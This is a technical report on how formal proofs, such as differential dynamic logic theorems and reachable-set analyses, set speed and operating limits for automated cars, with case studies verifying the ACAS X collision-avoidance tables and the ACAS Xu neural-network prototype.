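# How formal verification results set the operating limits of robots, vehicles and aircraft

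## Operating envelopes and the conditions of a proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually found or checked by computer, to show that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. It developed in circuit and software design, and engineers have since extended it to aircraft, cars, mobile robots and robot arms. A proof about such a machine always rests on assumptions. For example, a proof that a car will stop in time assumes that its brakes deliver a certain deceleration. Similarly, a proof that an airliner's collision-avoidance system, such as ACAS X, gives safe advice assumes that the pilots respond as its designers expect. Assumptions like these can become rules about the machine's speed, its distance from other objects and the weather it may operate in. If a proof fails, the rules may have to be tightened or the machine redesigned.

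### The permitted conditions

A machine's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which it may operate and actions it may take, including limits on speed, distance, place and weather. For automated vehicles, the most familiar part of the envelope is the operational design domain (ODD), the developer's written statement of the conditions an automated function is meant for. The standard definition, from the engineering society SAE International, covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, uses nearly the same wording.

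Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that this wording leaves "operating condition" undefined, and gives the idea a mathematical form. The operational domain is every combination of road, weather and traffic that vehicles might meet. The ODD of one vehicle is a subset of those combinations, and its boundaries are statements that compare an attribute with a value. In Shakeri's example, the road is a motorway, no pedestrians are present, and the speed is below 60 km/h. Each statement is true or false at a given time and place, so onboard software can check it as the vehicle drives. A new sensor or a design change alters the ODD, because the ODD belongs to the vehicle, not the road.

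The operating envelope can also change from minute to minute. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without driver input, distinguishes two speed limits. The manufacturer declares a "specified maximum speed" for optimum conditions. The system sets a "maximum operational speed" for the current weather and sensor performance, which may be much lower.

### Software, motion and the loop between them

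A braking car is a hybrid system because it combines discrete software decisions with continuous physical motion. The software sets an acceleration many times a second, and between those decisions the car moves according to a differential equation. A proof about the software alone would leave out the distance the car travels between decisions.

Many newer machines have a learned controller, meaning that the controller or the perception feeding it is trained on data rather than written as rules. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to verify such controllers. Many of the tools handle only simple feedforward neural networks of shallow or moderate depth, while leading robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which are far harder to analyse.

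The value of a proof about a learned controller depends heavily on the kind of property proved. An open-loop property concerns one output of the controller for a given set of inputs, such as "whenever the measured distance is under 20 m and the speed is over 10 m/s, the output is a braking command." A controller could satisfy this and still hit the obstacle, by braking too gently or by starting from a state in which no braking would help. A closed-loop property concerns how the controller and the physical system act on each other over time, such as "the car never reaches the obstacle." Stating a closed-loop property takes more work. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural-network controllers, gives a formal definition for which an analyst must supply the initial states, the equations of motion, the admissible disturbances, the network itself, the time step, the time horizon,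 the goal and the states that count as unsafe at each step.

A common way to prove a closed-loop property is to compute a reachable set, which contains all the states the system could be in after a given time. Suppose a car travels at 9.5 to 10.5 m/s and brakes at between 3 and 5 m/s². After one second it has covered between 7 and 9 m, and its speed is between 4.5 and 7.5 m/s. If the first 9 m of road are clear of obstacles, no run of the model has hit anything by then. Together, the two ranges form a box that includes some states the car can't reach, such as having covered 9 m and slowed to 4.5 m/s. Verification tools use such overestimates because exact sets often can't be computed. An overlap between the box and an unsafe region therefore doesn't establish whether the system can reach that region, since the overlap may contain only states that never occur. An analyst can also compute backwards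 from a crash to find the states that could lead to one. The states outside that set are candidates for the operating envelope.

### The form of a safety theorem

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language that *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes as made specifically for verifying hybrid systems. Its basic safety statement has the form

P → [α] Q

where α is a model of the system, P a precondition and Q the safety property. According to the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the statement is valid when Q holds after all runs of α that start in a state where P holds. A small case comes from *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* (2017), a paper on a theorem prover for this logic. A person stands on an escalator at height x, at least 2, and the escalator moves at a speed v that is zero or positive. Again and again, the person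 either rides or, if x is greater than 1, takes one step down. The theorem is that x never falls below 0. Drop the condition on v, so that the escalator may run downwards, and the theorem is false. Anyone who relied on it would have to keep the escalator from running in reverse, and the precondition would have become an operating rule.

Models of vehicles need more parts. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, use the pattern

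init → [(env; aux; ctrl; plant)∗] guarantee

for an automated car that must stop for stationary obstacles. In each cycle the environment (env) places an obstacle, an ordinary driving program (aux) requests an acceleration, a safety controller (ctrl) accepts or overrides the request, and the car (plant) moves until the next cycle. The star means that the cycle repeats any number of times. The driving program may be a black box, learned or otherwise, because the proof needs only bounds on what it can request.

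This formula has two kinds of assumptions: initial conditions, which must hold at the start, and assumptions about the environment, which must hold in every cycle. The claim does not cover runs that break an environment assumption. Selvaraj and colleagues write that the environment assumptions define the operational domain, and that some are unavoidable because no controller is safe if an obstacle may appear directly in front of a moving car.

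To prove the formula, the analyst looks for a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true through each cycle, and implies the guarantee. For a car approaching an obstacle, a natural invariant is that the remaining distance is at least the braking distance. If every cycle preserves this condition, the car is safe however long it drives.

A proof can cover more than one controller. A control envelope specifies which actions are safe in which states. It is narrower than an operating envelope because it covers only the controller's choices, not the weather or the place. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that derives control envelopes automatically and makes them as permissive as it can. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) explains that their advantage is separating safety from performance. The proof fixes the set of safe inputs, and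 any optimiser may then choose among them for comfort or speed.

### A braking example

A vehicle detects obstacles at distance d, takes time r to react, and then brakes at a constant rate b. While it reacts it covers v·r, and while it brakes it covers v²/(2b). It stops before a stationary obstacle if

v·r + v²/(2b) ≤ d.

Solving for v turns the precondition into a speed cap:

v ≤ −b·r + √(b²r² + 2bd).

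| Detection distance d | Reaction time r | Braking rate b | Speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | about 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| 25 m | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | about 13.5 m/s (49 km/h) |
| 40 m | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | about 14.1 m/s (51 km/h) |
| 40 m | 0.8 s | 5 m/s² | about 16.4 m/s (59 km/h) |
| 60 m | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | about 22.1 m/s (80 km/h) |

Fog or a wet road can lower the speed cap without changing the software or the logic of the proof. If fog cuts the distance at which the sensors can guarantee detection from 40 m to 25 m, the cap falls by about 4 m/s. If a wet road cuts braking from 5 to 3 m/s², it falls by almost as much.

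The inequality also assumes that the car holds its speed while it reacts. The correct controller in Selvaraj and colleagues' example allows for the car to keep accelerating until its next decision. With an acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during the half second, the first cap in the table drops from 17.7 to about 16.7 m/s.

Regulators use the same arithmetic. UN Regulation No. 157 ties the top speed a manufacturer may declare to the forward detection range, assuming braking at 5 m/s². A system needs a range of at least 46 m for speeds up to 60 km/h, 90 m for 100 km/h and 150 m for 130 km/h. Subtracting the braking distance leaves about half a second of travel in each entry above 60 km/h and about 1.1 seconds in the more cautious 60 km/h entry. The regulation defines detection range as a distance at which recognition is reliable even after the sensors have aged. It acknowledges that the range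 and the deceleration are not achievable everywhere, for example on slippery roads, and requires the system to lower its own maximum speed when either is not. An independent technical service checks the declared distance by physical test rather than by proof, measuring whether the car detects road users at that distance.

### From a failed proof to a new limit

Suppose a developer wants the vehicle that detects obstacles at 40 m to drive at 20 m/s. The attempt to prove this speed safe fails, and a verification tool can return a counterexample, a specific situation in which the safety property is violated. Here, the obstacle is 40 m ahead. The vehicle travels 10 m before it starts braking, brakes over the remaining 30 m, and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

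A failed proof attempt does not always produce a counterexample. Some methods look for a barrier certificate, a function whose level curve separates the starting states from the unsafe ones so that no run can cross it. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that, for nonlinear systems, failing to find a certificate permits no conclusion about safety. Falsification instead searches for runs that violate the requirement, and Manganaris and colleagues describe it as easier to scale than proof. Any violation it finds shows that the model is unsafe, but a search that finds none does not prove the model safe. Developers may therefore have to restrict a machine that they cannot prove safe, without knowing whether it is unsafe.

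The developer can narrow the limits, in this case to 17.7 m/s, or redesign the system. A sensor that guarantees detection at 60 m, for example, would permit 22.1 m/s. The developer can also add a run-time monitor, software that checks during operation whether the proof's assumptions or a safety condition still hold. In a design called run-time assurance, the monitor switches control from an unverified controller to a simpler trusted one before the machine breaks a limit. The car of Selvaraj and colleagues has this structure, with a safety controller that overrides the ordinary driving program.

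Monitors must also be verified. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) argues that a monitor's observations are relevant to safety only if a proof connects the two. It derives monitors from the verified model, together with fallback controllers that take over after a violation. A monitor must also act early enough. If the guaranteed detection distance drops suddenly from 40 m to 25 m while the car is travelling at 17.7 m/s, the car needs half a second to react and another 0.8 seconds of braking to slow to the new speed cap. The proof does not cover the car during those 1.3 seconds, so a useful monitor has to respond to fog before the car reaches it.

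Once the machine is in operation, it produces field data. EU Regulation 2022/1426 defines in-service monitoring as the collection of data, by the manufacturer and from other sources, on how safely the system performs in the field. In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal for a UN technical regulation that combines monitoring after deployment with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its use. Developers can use field data to correct a proof's assumptions. If the logs show that cars with worn tyres brake at only 3 m/s² in the rain, the old value of b is wrong for those conditions. The developer then repeats the proof with the new value, and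 the speed cap for rain becomes 14.1 m/s.

Ideally, engineers would use a proof to set limits in the field and then use field data to recheck the proof. This cycle combines separate practices, and a manufacturer can collect field data for years without ever rechecking a proof.

The loop can also widen an envelope. Suppose the first analysis of the vehicle's software could guarantee a reaction only within 0.8 seconds, which gives a cap of 16.4 m/s. If a more precise analysis then proves 0.5 seconds, the cap rises to 17.7 m/s with the same car and software. Tighter reachable sets have the same effect, because they exclude states that the vehicle cannot reach but that made a safe speed look doubtful. Better equipment widens the limits too. UN Regulation No. 157 originally capped speed at 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h for systems with sufficient detection range.

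### Where the model and the machine can part

A valid proof can still mislead, because of an error in the specification, in the model of the world or in the implementation.

The specification may state the wrong property. Selvaraj and colleagues guarantee that the car's position never passes the obstacle's. A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies this guarantee, and so does one that brakes so hard that the vehicle behind hits it. Manganaris and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot told to keep returning to its charging station can comply by never leaving. Field data may reveal such a mistake, but a monitor that checks the same faulty property will not.

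The model of the world may leave out something that happens, such as brakes fading, an obstacle moving, or a sensor missing a dark object on a dark road. Selvaraj and colleagues show a subtler problem, in which each assumption looks reasonable by itself. Their model allows an obstacle to appear anywhere, provided the car could still brake in time. A faulty safety controller checks only that the car will not reach the obstacle within the next cycle, and ignores the distance it will then need to stop. In their example, the car starts at rest one metre from an obstacle and accelerates at 1.8 m/s² for one second. It is then 0.1 m from the obstacle, moving at 1.8 m/s, and needs more than half a metre to stop, so it will crash if the obstacle stays put. But in the next cycle the model's assumption rules out any obstacle that is too close to brake for, so the proof covers only the runs in which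 the obstacle moves away. The KeYmaera X prover therefore accepts the faulty controller as safe.

The remedy is to require a stronger invariant that implies the environment assumption, so that the controller itself must keep the car able to stop. The proof then fails for the faulty controller and succeeds for a corrected one that adds the stopping distance to its check. The same paper describes assumptions so strict that the controller never has to act. A developer can test for this by deleting the controller from the model. If the proof still succeeds, it has verified nothing about the controller. Both errors matter for operating limits because a developer would read the proof as covering the whole stated domain when it leaves out the dangerous part.

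Finally, the implementation may differ from the controller in the model. The proof treats speeds as exact real numbers, while the computer rounds them. The model's controller decides at least every T seconds, but an overloaded processor may be late. A programmer may mistype the inequality. Some research tries to narrow this gap between the proof and the running code. *HyPLC* (2019) covers translating programs for industrial control computers into dL models, with a water-treatment testbed as its case study. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* addresses the numerical tools that compute safe sets, with the goal of end-to-end correctness guarantees.

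### Worst-case proofs and statistical guarantees

The theorems so far give worst-case guarantees, meaning that the property holds in every run that meets the assumptions. Samari and colleagues point out that such proofs have typically needed an accurate mathematical model, and that in practice the model is often missing, too simple or too complex to use. Their survey covers methods that derive guarantees of varying strength from recorded data instead.

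A statistical guarantee is qualified by a probability and a confidence level. Suppose a developer measures 1,000 emergency stops, independent of each other and typical of the conditions of use, and every one reaches a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². The developer can then claim with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.3 per cent of stops in those conditions, or one in 330, fall short of that figure. This is useful evidence, but it does not apply to ice if the tests took place on dry roads.

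Other methods draw a worst-case claim from finite data by assuming something about how the system behaves between measurements. The most common assumption is a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. Suppose a safety margin is at least 1 m at every tested point, every untested condition lies within 0.1 units of a tested one, and the margin can change by at most 5 m per unit. The margin is then at least 0.5 m everywhere, but this conclusion depends on the 5 m limit being correct. Samari and colleagues also list guarantees that use known structure, such as monotonicity, where increasing one quantity never decreases another.

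A single argument often combines worst-case and statistical guarantees. The braking theorem is a worst-case result, and its 40 m detection range may come from tests in which the sensor detected the obstacle 999 times out of 1,000. The theorem still holds for every obstacle the sensor detects at 40 m, but the claim about the car on the road is then statistical, and no improvement to the proof can make that claim stronger than the sensor data.

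## ACAS X: proved safe regions for airliner collision advice

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger aircraft must carry. ACAS X chooses its advice by statistical optimisation, which makes a near collision unlikely but does not show in which situations the advice is always safe. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues set out to identify those situations in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), with FAA funding and in close contact with the development team.

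### The score table

TCAS follows fixed rules, whereas ACAS X looks up its advice in a table of scores that its designers computed in advance. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the aircraft move from one state to the next with probabilities that depend on the current state and the advice given. They assigned a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an advisory, because pilots lose patience with a system that interrupts them needlessly. An optimiser uses these penalties to calculate the expected score of each possible advisory in each state.

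In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, interpolates between the nearest table entries and picks the advisory with the best score. It may then correct the result with "online scores" for factors the table omits, such as nearness to the ground. The advice is always vertical. Some advisories require a manoeuvre, such as climbing at 1,500 ft/min or more, and others only forbid one, such as "do not climb". It can also report "clear of conflict", which leaves the pilot free to fly as before. The system can change its advice every second.

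The two penalties conflict. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) say they aim to find where the advice is safe and where the design trades some safety for fewer interruptions.

### Where an advisory is safe

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The other aircraft, called the intruder, must therefore stay out of a puck-shaped zone centred on the airliner, 1,000 ft across and 200 ft thick. No system can guarantee this from every starting point, since two aircraft flying head-on may already be too close to avoid each other. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out, for each advisory, the relative positions and speeds from which following it always prevents a near mid-air collision. They call this set the advisory's safe region.

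The construction begins with the weakest response that still counts as obeying. For the 1,500 ft/min climb, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravitational acceleration (g/4) until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then holds it. With initial vertical speed v, target speed u and acceleration a, the height gained after time t is

h(t) = v·t + a·t²/2 until the aircraft reaches u, and

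h(t) = u·t − (u − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

Seen from the side, the path is a parabola followed by a straight line. An intruder is in the safe region if it lies below or to the side of every position the puck takes along this path. An intruder above the path is not in the safe region, because the advisory allows the pilot to climb faster than this path requires and so reach it. For a descent, the geometry is flipped vertically.

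Jeannin and colleagues reduce three-dimensional encounters to this two-dimensional picture by assuming that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed. The intruder's track relative to the airliner is then a straight line when seen from above. If that line misses the 500 ft circle, there is no danger. If it crosses the circle, the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one in a vertical plane, with an adjusted distance and puck width.

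The model also allows pilots up to 5 seconds to begin complying with a first advisory, and 3 seconds when the system strengthens an earlier one. For a strengthened advisory, it assumes the pilot complies with a greater acceleration, g/3. During the delay, the pilot may accelerate in either vertical direction at up to g/3, and the safe region has to cover the worst choice.

The same advisory in the same place can be provably safe for one pilot reaction time and not for another. For example, an airliner in level flight receives the 1,500 ft/min climb advisory when an intruder at the same height is 4,000 ft ahead and closing at 180 ft/s. The intruder comes within 500 ft horizontally after about 19 seconds. If the pilot reacts at once, the airliner is by then about 450 ft higher. If the pilot first lets the aircraft sink for 3 seconds, the margin shrinks to about 160 ft, which is still enough.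 After 5 seconds of sinking, the airliner is about 160 ft below the intruder and climbing into its path.

### The theorem

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which uses ACAS X as a test case for newer proof methods, gives the safety theorem in a compact form:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)∗] nocol

This formula has the form P → [α] Q from differential dynamic logic. L means that the current advisory is safe for the current positions and speeds, and init contains simple facts, such as certain constants being non-negative. In each cycle, the system either keeps the current advisory (skip) or issues a new one that passes the test ?L. The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move. The guarantee, nocol, is that no near mid-air collision occurs.

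Jeannin and colleagues proved the theorem in KeYmaera, the forerunner of the KeYmaera X prover. They wrote L in two ways. The first version refers to every future moment along the path, which suits the proof but is awkward to evaluate. The second describes the edges of the safe region as inequalities that a computer can check with simple arithmetic. A further machine-checked proof shows that the two versions are equivalent.

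Accelerations, delays and the size of the puck appear in these formulas as symbols, so an engineer can change their values without repeating the proof. The theorem covers any system that issues only advisories that pass the test, because it does not depend on the score table. The remaining work was to find out whether ACAS X meets that condition.

### Checking the table against the theorem

The table stores its scores at grid points. Run 13, the version that Jeannin and colleagues examined, combines 187 directions of relative motion, 37 horizontal speeds, 101 distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 height differences and 33 states of the current advisory. This gives 648,591,384,375 points. They checked the advisory at every point, but excluded a recently added advisory for encounters with several aircraft because the model could not represent it.

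A point counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and another advisory would have passed. The "Clear of conflict" advisory passed if a safe advisory would still be available one second later.

| Result | 3-second pilot delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, or no safer alternative | 633.4 billion (97.7%) | 633.0 billion (97.6%) |
| Counterexamples | 15.2 billion (2.3%) | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |

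The 97.7% in the first row includes points where no advisory passes the test as well as points where the advice is provably safe, and the published figures do not separate the two. The remaining 2.3% of points cannot be read as 2.3% of encounters, because the designers placed grid points closer together where danger is greater and the count ignores how often aircraft are in each state. The 3-second delay is also shorter than the 5 seconds the model allows for a first advisory. Oddly, a quicker pilot produces slightly more counterexamples, probably because a faster reaction makes more alternative advisories safe, so more of the table's unsafe choices count as counterexamples.

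The individual cases were more useful to the designers than the percentages. In one, an airliner is climbing at 3,000 ft/min. An intruder 4,000 ft ahead and 1,200 ft higher is descending at the same rate, and the two are closing horizontally at 180 ft/s. If neither pilot maneuvers, they reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, still more than 1,800 ft apart. By the time the intruder comes within 500 ft horizontally, the airliner is more than 700 ft above it.

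The table's advice here is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once climbs another 155 ft before levelling off in about six seconds. The intruder continues down towards that height. After about 19 seconds it is within 500 ft horizontally and only about 70 ft vertically, so the advisory has caused a near mid-air collision. Jeannin and colleagues inspected the table and traced the fault largely to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. The developers were improving the timing components when the paper appeared. The failed check led to a change in the design, and the airliner's operating limits stayed the same.

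Other counterexamples are more marginal. In one, the table gives no advice although an intruder is 150 ft away horizontally and 1,000 ft above, descending at 3,000 ft/min. If the airliner climbs for a second before the system orders a descent, the intruder enters the puck at 484 ft horizontally and 99.84 ft vertically. With a slightly smaller puck, this case would not be a counterexample.

### False alarms and missing cases

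The safe regions are strict in a way that affects the count of counterexamples. An advisory passes only if the pilot could follow it forever without danger, but the real system can change its advisory every second. For example, an airliner is in level flight and an intruder is 20,000 ft ahead and 1,000 ft higher, closing at 500 ft/s and descending at 1,500 ft/min. "Do not climb" permits the airliner to stay level, and if it does so for 40 seconds the two meet, so the advisory fails the test. Yet ACAS X could wait 20 seconds and then order a descent of 1,500 ft/min. Even if the pilot drifted upwards for 3 seconds before accelerating downwards at g/3 to comply, the airliner would pass more than 200 ft below the intruder. A counterexample of this kind is a false alarm, provided that the system issues the second advisory in time.

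Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that ACAS X would have corrected itself in many of their counterexamples. Their 2016 paper adds a second kind of region, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still make the encounter safe. This is a fairer test of advisories that only forbid a manoeuvre, because ACAS X often issues them as a first step.

The straight-line analysis still exposed hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions in early versions of ACAS X that standard simulation and testing had missed, according to Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017) in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*. The group had been the system's independent verification team since 2013. Some of these unsafe conditions may have been false alarms of the kind just described, but the timing error shows that not all of them were.

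Other simplifications can instead hide danger. The model assumes perfect knowledge of the intruder's position and speed. It also assumes that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, has no collision-avoidance system of its own and is the only other aircraft. The comparison ignores the online scores, so neither the model nor the check accounts for the ground, and a descent can count as safe at any altitude.

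The comparison also checked advisories only at grid points, not between them. Checking the corners of a grid cell is enough if they all give the same advisory. If they differ, interpolation can select an advisory inside the cell that is not the best choice at any corner, so the comparison never examined it. For such cells, Jeannin and colleagues proposed proving that no unsafe advisory could be optimal anywhere inside the cell.

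The 2017 work removed several of these restrictions for Run 15, the final version. Kouskoulas and colleagues first find the time intervals in which the aircraft could be within 500 ft of each other horizontally, for turning as well as straight flight. In their example of two circling aircraft, the intervals run from 11.2 to 20.7 seconds and from 43.5 to 53.0 seconds. They then compute the range of altitudes each aircraft could reach and require the ranges to stay apart during those intervals. The method handles errors in the intruder's measured altitude, coordinated advice to two equipped aircraft, and encounters with more than two aircraft, but its results for coordinated advice cover only part of the system's state space.

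All of this work still assumes that pilots follow the advice. In March 2026 The Air Current, an aviation news service, cited FAA figures showing that 65 per cent of pilots comply with TCAS instructions to climb and 70 per cent with instructions to descend. Compliance is lower near the ground. ACAS X produces fewer nuisance alerts, which may improve those rates, but the theorem does not apply when a pilot ignores the advice.

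### Three ways to use the safe regions

A comparison can reveal a bad entry in the table without preventing the next one. Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways of building the safe regions into ACAS X with its developers:

- **In the optimisation.** The designers would give a prohibitive score to any advisory outside its safe region and recompute the table. This feeds the proof most directly into the design, but someone must decide how large the penalty should be.
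- **As a final check.** Software would test each advisory just before the pilot receives it and substitute a safe one if necessary, as a run-time monitor derived from a proof would. This option carries the strongest guarantee while the model's assumptions hold, at the price of an extra component that makes decisions.
- **As an online score.** The safe regions would join the existing corrections for ground proximity and coordination. It fits the present architecture best, though its effect would depend on how the new score interacted with the others.

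The final check was developed only as far as a research prototype. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues used safety proofs to build a controller that monitors ACAS X and overrides it. To disturb the pilot as little as possible, the controller waits to intervene until the last moment when a safe action is still available. They note that when verification finds a problem, it is often unclear how to use the result to improve the system.

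No public evidence shows that the FAA put any of the three options into the ACAS X standard. In the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems*, Maggard (2023) credits ACAS Xa, the airliner version, with a lower probability of near mid-air collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts. These claims are statistical, and the presentation mentions no check against proved regions. The available evidence suggests that the proofs influenced the product by exposing faults during development, and that the FAA did not make them a condition of approval.

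The clearest operating limit on ACAS Xa comes from TCAS, not from the proofs. Neither system gives climb or descend instructions below 1,000 ft above the ground. The Air Current traces this limit to the 1970s and 1980s, when transponders could not distinguish an airborne threat from an aircraft waiting on the runway. Designers kept it in ACAS Xa so that the system would behave as crews trained on TCAS expected. The limit became controversial after an airliner and an army helicopter collided at about 300 ft near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The safe regions do not show whether an aircraft close to take-off or landing could climb or descend fast enough to comply if the limit were lowered.

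The FAA issued an equipment standard for ACAS Xa in February 2020 and stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. By March 2026 it had not certified a commercial ACAS X product. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Washington collision, wants ACAS X on every aircraft that now carries TCAS. In May 2026 the FAA agreed to update its standards but did not commit to requiring ACAS X, and The Air Current judged that years could pass before airlines use it at scale. ACAS X also needs equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts. That obstacle may shrink, because congressional negotiators agreed in principle in November 2026 to require the equipment in crowded airspace, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The FAA has also issued standards for ACAS Xu, a related system for large drones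 that researchers have tried to run on neural networks.

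## ACAS Xu neural networks: safe only at some speeds

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for large drones, and it advises turns where the airliner version advises climbs and descents. Its developers used a score table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 MB. Checking every table entry, as was done for ACAS X, does not show what these networks will advise in the situations between entries.

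The ACAS Xu neural networks studied here are an early research prototype, not the system the FAA has standardised, so their faults are not evidence about that system. They matter to this report because researchers have studied them more closely than almost any other learned controller, and because one of the proofs about them holds only for a certain range of speeds.

### Forty-five small networks

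*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype. Seven quantities define an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations.

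Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" lets the drone continue on its course. The other four are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

Each network has 300 units in six layers between its input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on unchanged; otherwise it outputs 0. Engineers call this kind of unit a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

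### Proof by cases

A ReLU is linear in each of its two cases. If an analyst fixes the case for every unit, the network becomes a linear function, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, can decide whether any input violates a property. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, far too many to try.

Many of these combinations never need checking. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and it outputs their sum. The claim is that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If x is positive or zero, the second unit returns 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, the first unit returns 0 and the output is −x. Neither can exceed 1, so the claim is true. If the claim covered only inputs between 0.2 and 1, the first unit would always return x and the second would always return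 0, so there would be no need to split the proof into cases.

Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, delays splitting units into their two cases. It lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds on each unit's value, which determines which case applies to more of the units. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the case for all the rest.

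One of the ten properties Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. They gave the Reluplex solver the input ranges for such encounters and had it search for an input that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score, which would make it the network's output. Reluplex proved that no such input exists for any of the 42 networks they tested, taking just under eight hours in total.

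One network failed another property by contradicting the table in an encounter with a large vertical separation, and the researchers planned to retrain it. A further property, which required that "clear of conflict" never score worst when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. In this case the property was at fault, because the failures came from the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, which the researchers judged acceptable.

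All ten properties are open-loop, so a network could satisfy the head-on property by turning the drone the wrong way, or by turning it and reversing the turn a second later. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the safe regions of ACAS X to show that the advice avoids collisions.

Open-loop checks can still expose dangerous behaviour. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports a check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network using Marabou, a later tool from the Reluplex researchers. The aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, but not always from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

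### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to determine through closed-loop analysis whether a drone that follows the advice stays clear of the intruder for every permitted speed and direction of approach.

The verification makes assumptions that favour the networks. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the drone also keeps its speed and follows each advisory immediately and exactly. The sensors make no errors, and the model checks for collisions only once a second. A real system faces worse conditions, so a collision under these assumptions is strong evidence against the networks, but a proof of safety under them is only a first step.

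The method first changes the software so that it rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before a network runs. The network can then receive only a limited number of inputs, and running it on each one shows what it advises. This works for a network of any size or type.

Simulating every possible encounter forwards would still take too long, so Bak and Tran start from the collisions:

1. They divide all near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally with no vertical separation left, into small cells. With a grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 cells.
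2. For each cell, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. At a constant turn rate, one second of flight is a linear transformation, which they can reverse exactly.
3. They run the networks on the grid points in that earlier region and keep only the states in which a network gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. They repeat the last two steps. If no states are left, no encounter can end in that cell. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart (ten nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, the rounded system has a collision.
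5. They replay that encounter on the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is genuine. If not, they refine the grid and search again.

### Collisions and safe speeds

The networks were designed for drone speeds of 100 to 1,200 ft/s and intruder speeds of up to 1,200 ft/s. Over this full range, the search usually took no more than a minute to find a collision between an intruder and a drone using the original networks.

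In one example, a drone flies at 140 ft/s and an intruder approaches from the side at 1,113 ft/s. The networks advise a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, yet 56 seconds later the aircraft are only 309 ft apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or an extra advisory not to turn might fix this.

Another example is more worrying because the networks' advice creates the danger. A fast intruder is coming up behind a drone that is already moving out of its path. If the drone kept flying straight, the two would pass more than 4,000 ft apart. But the networks advise a long right turn, which takes the drone back into the intruder's path and within about 250 ft of it.

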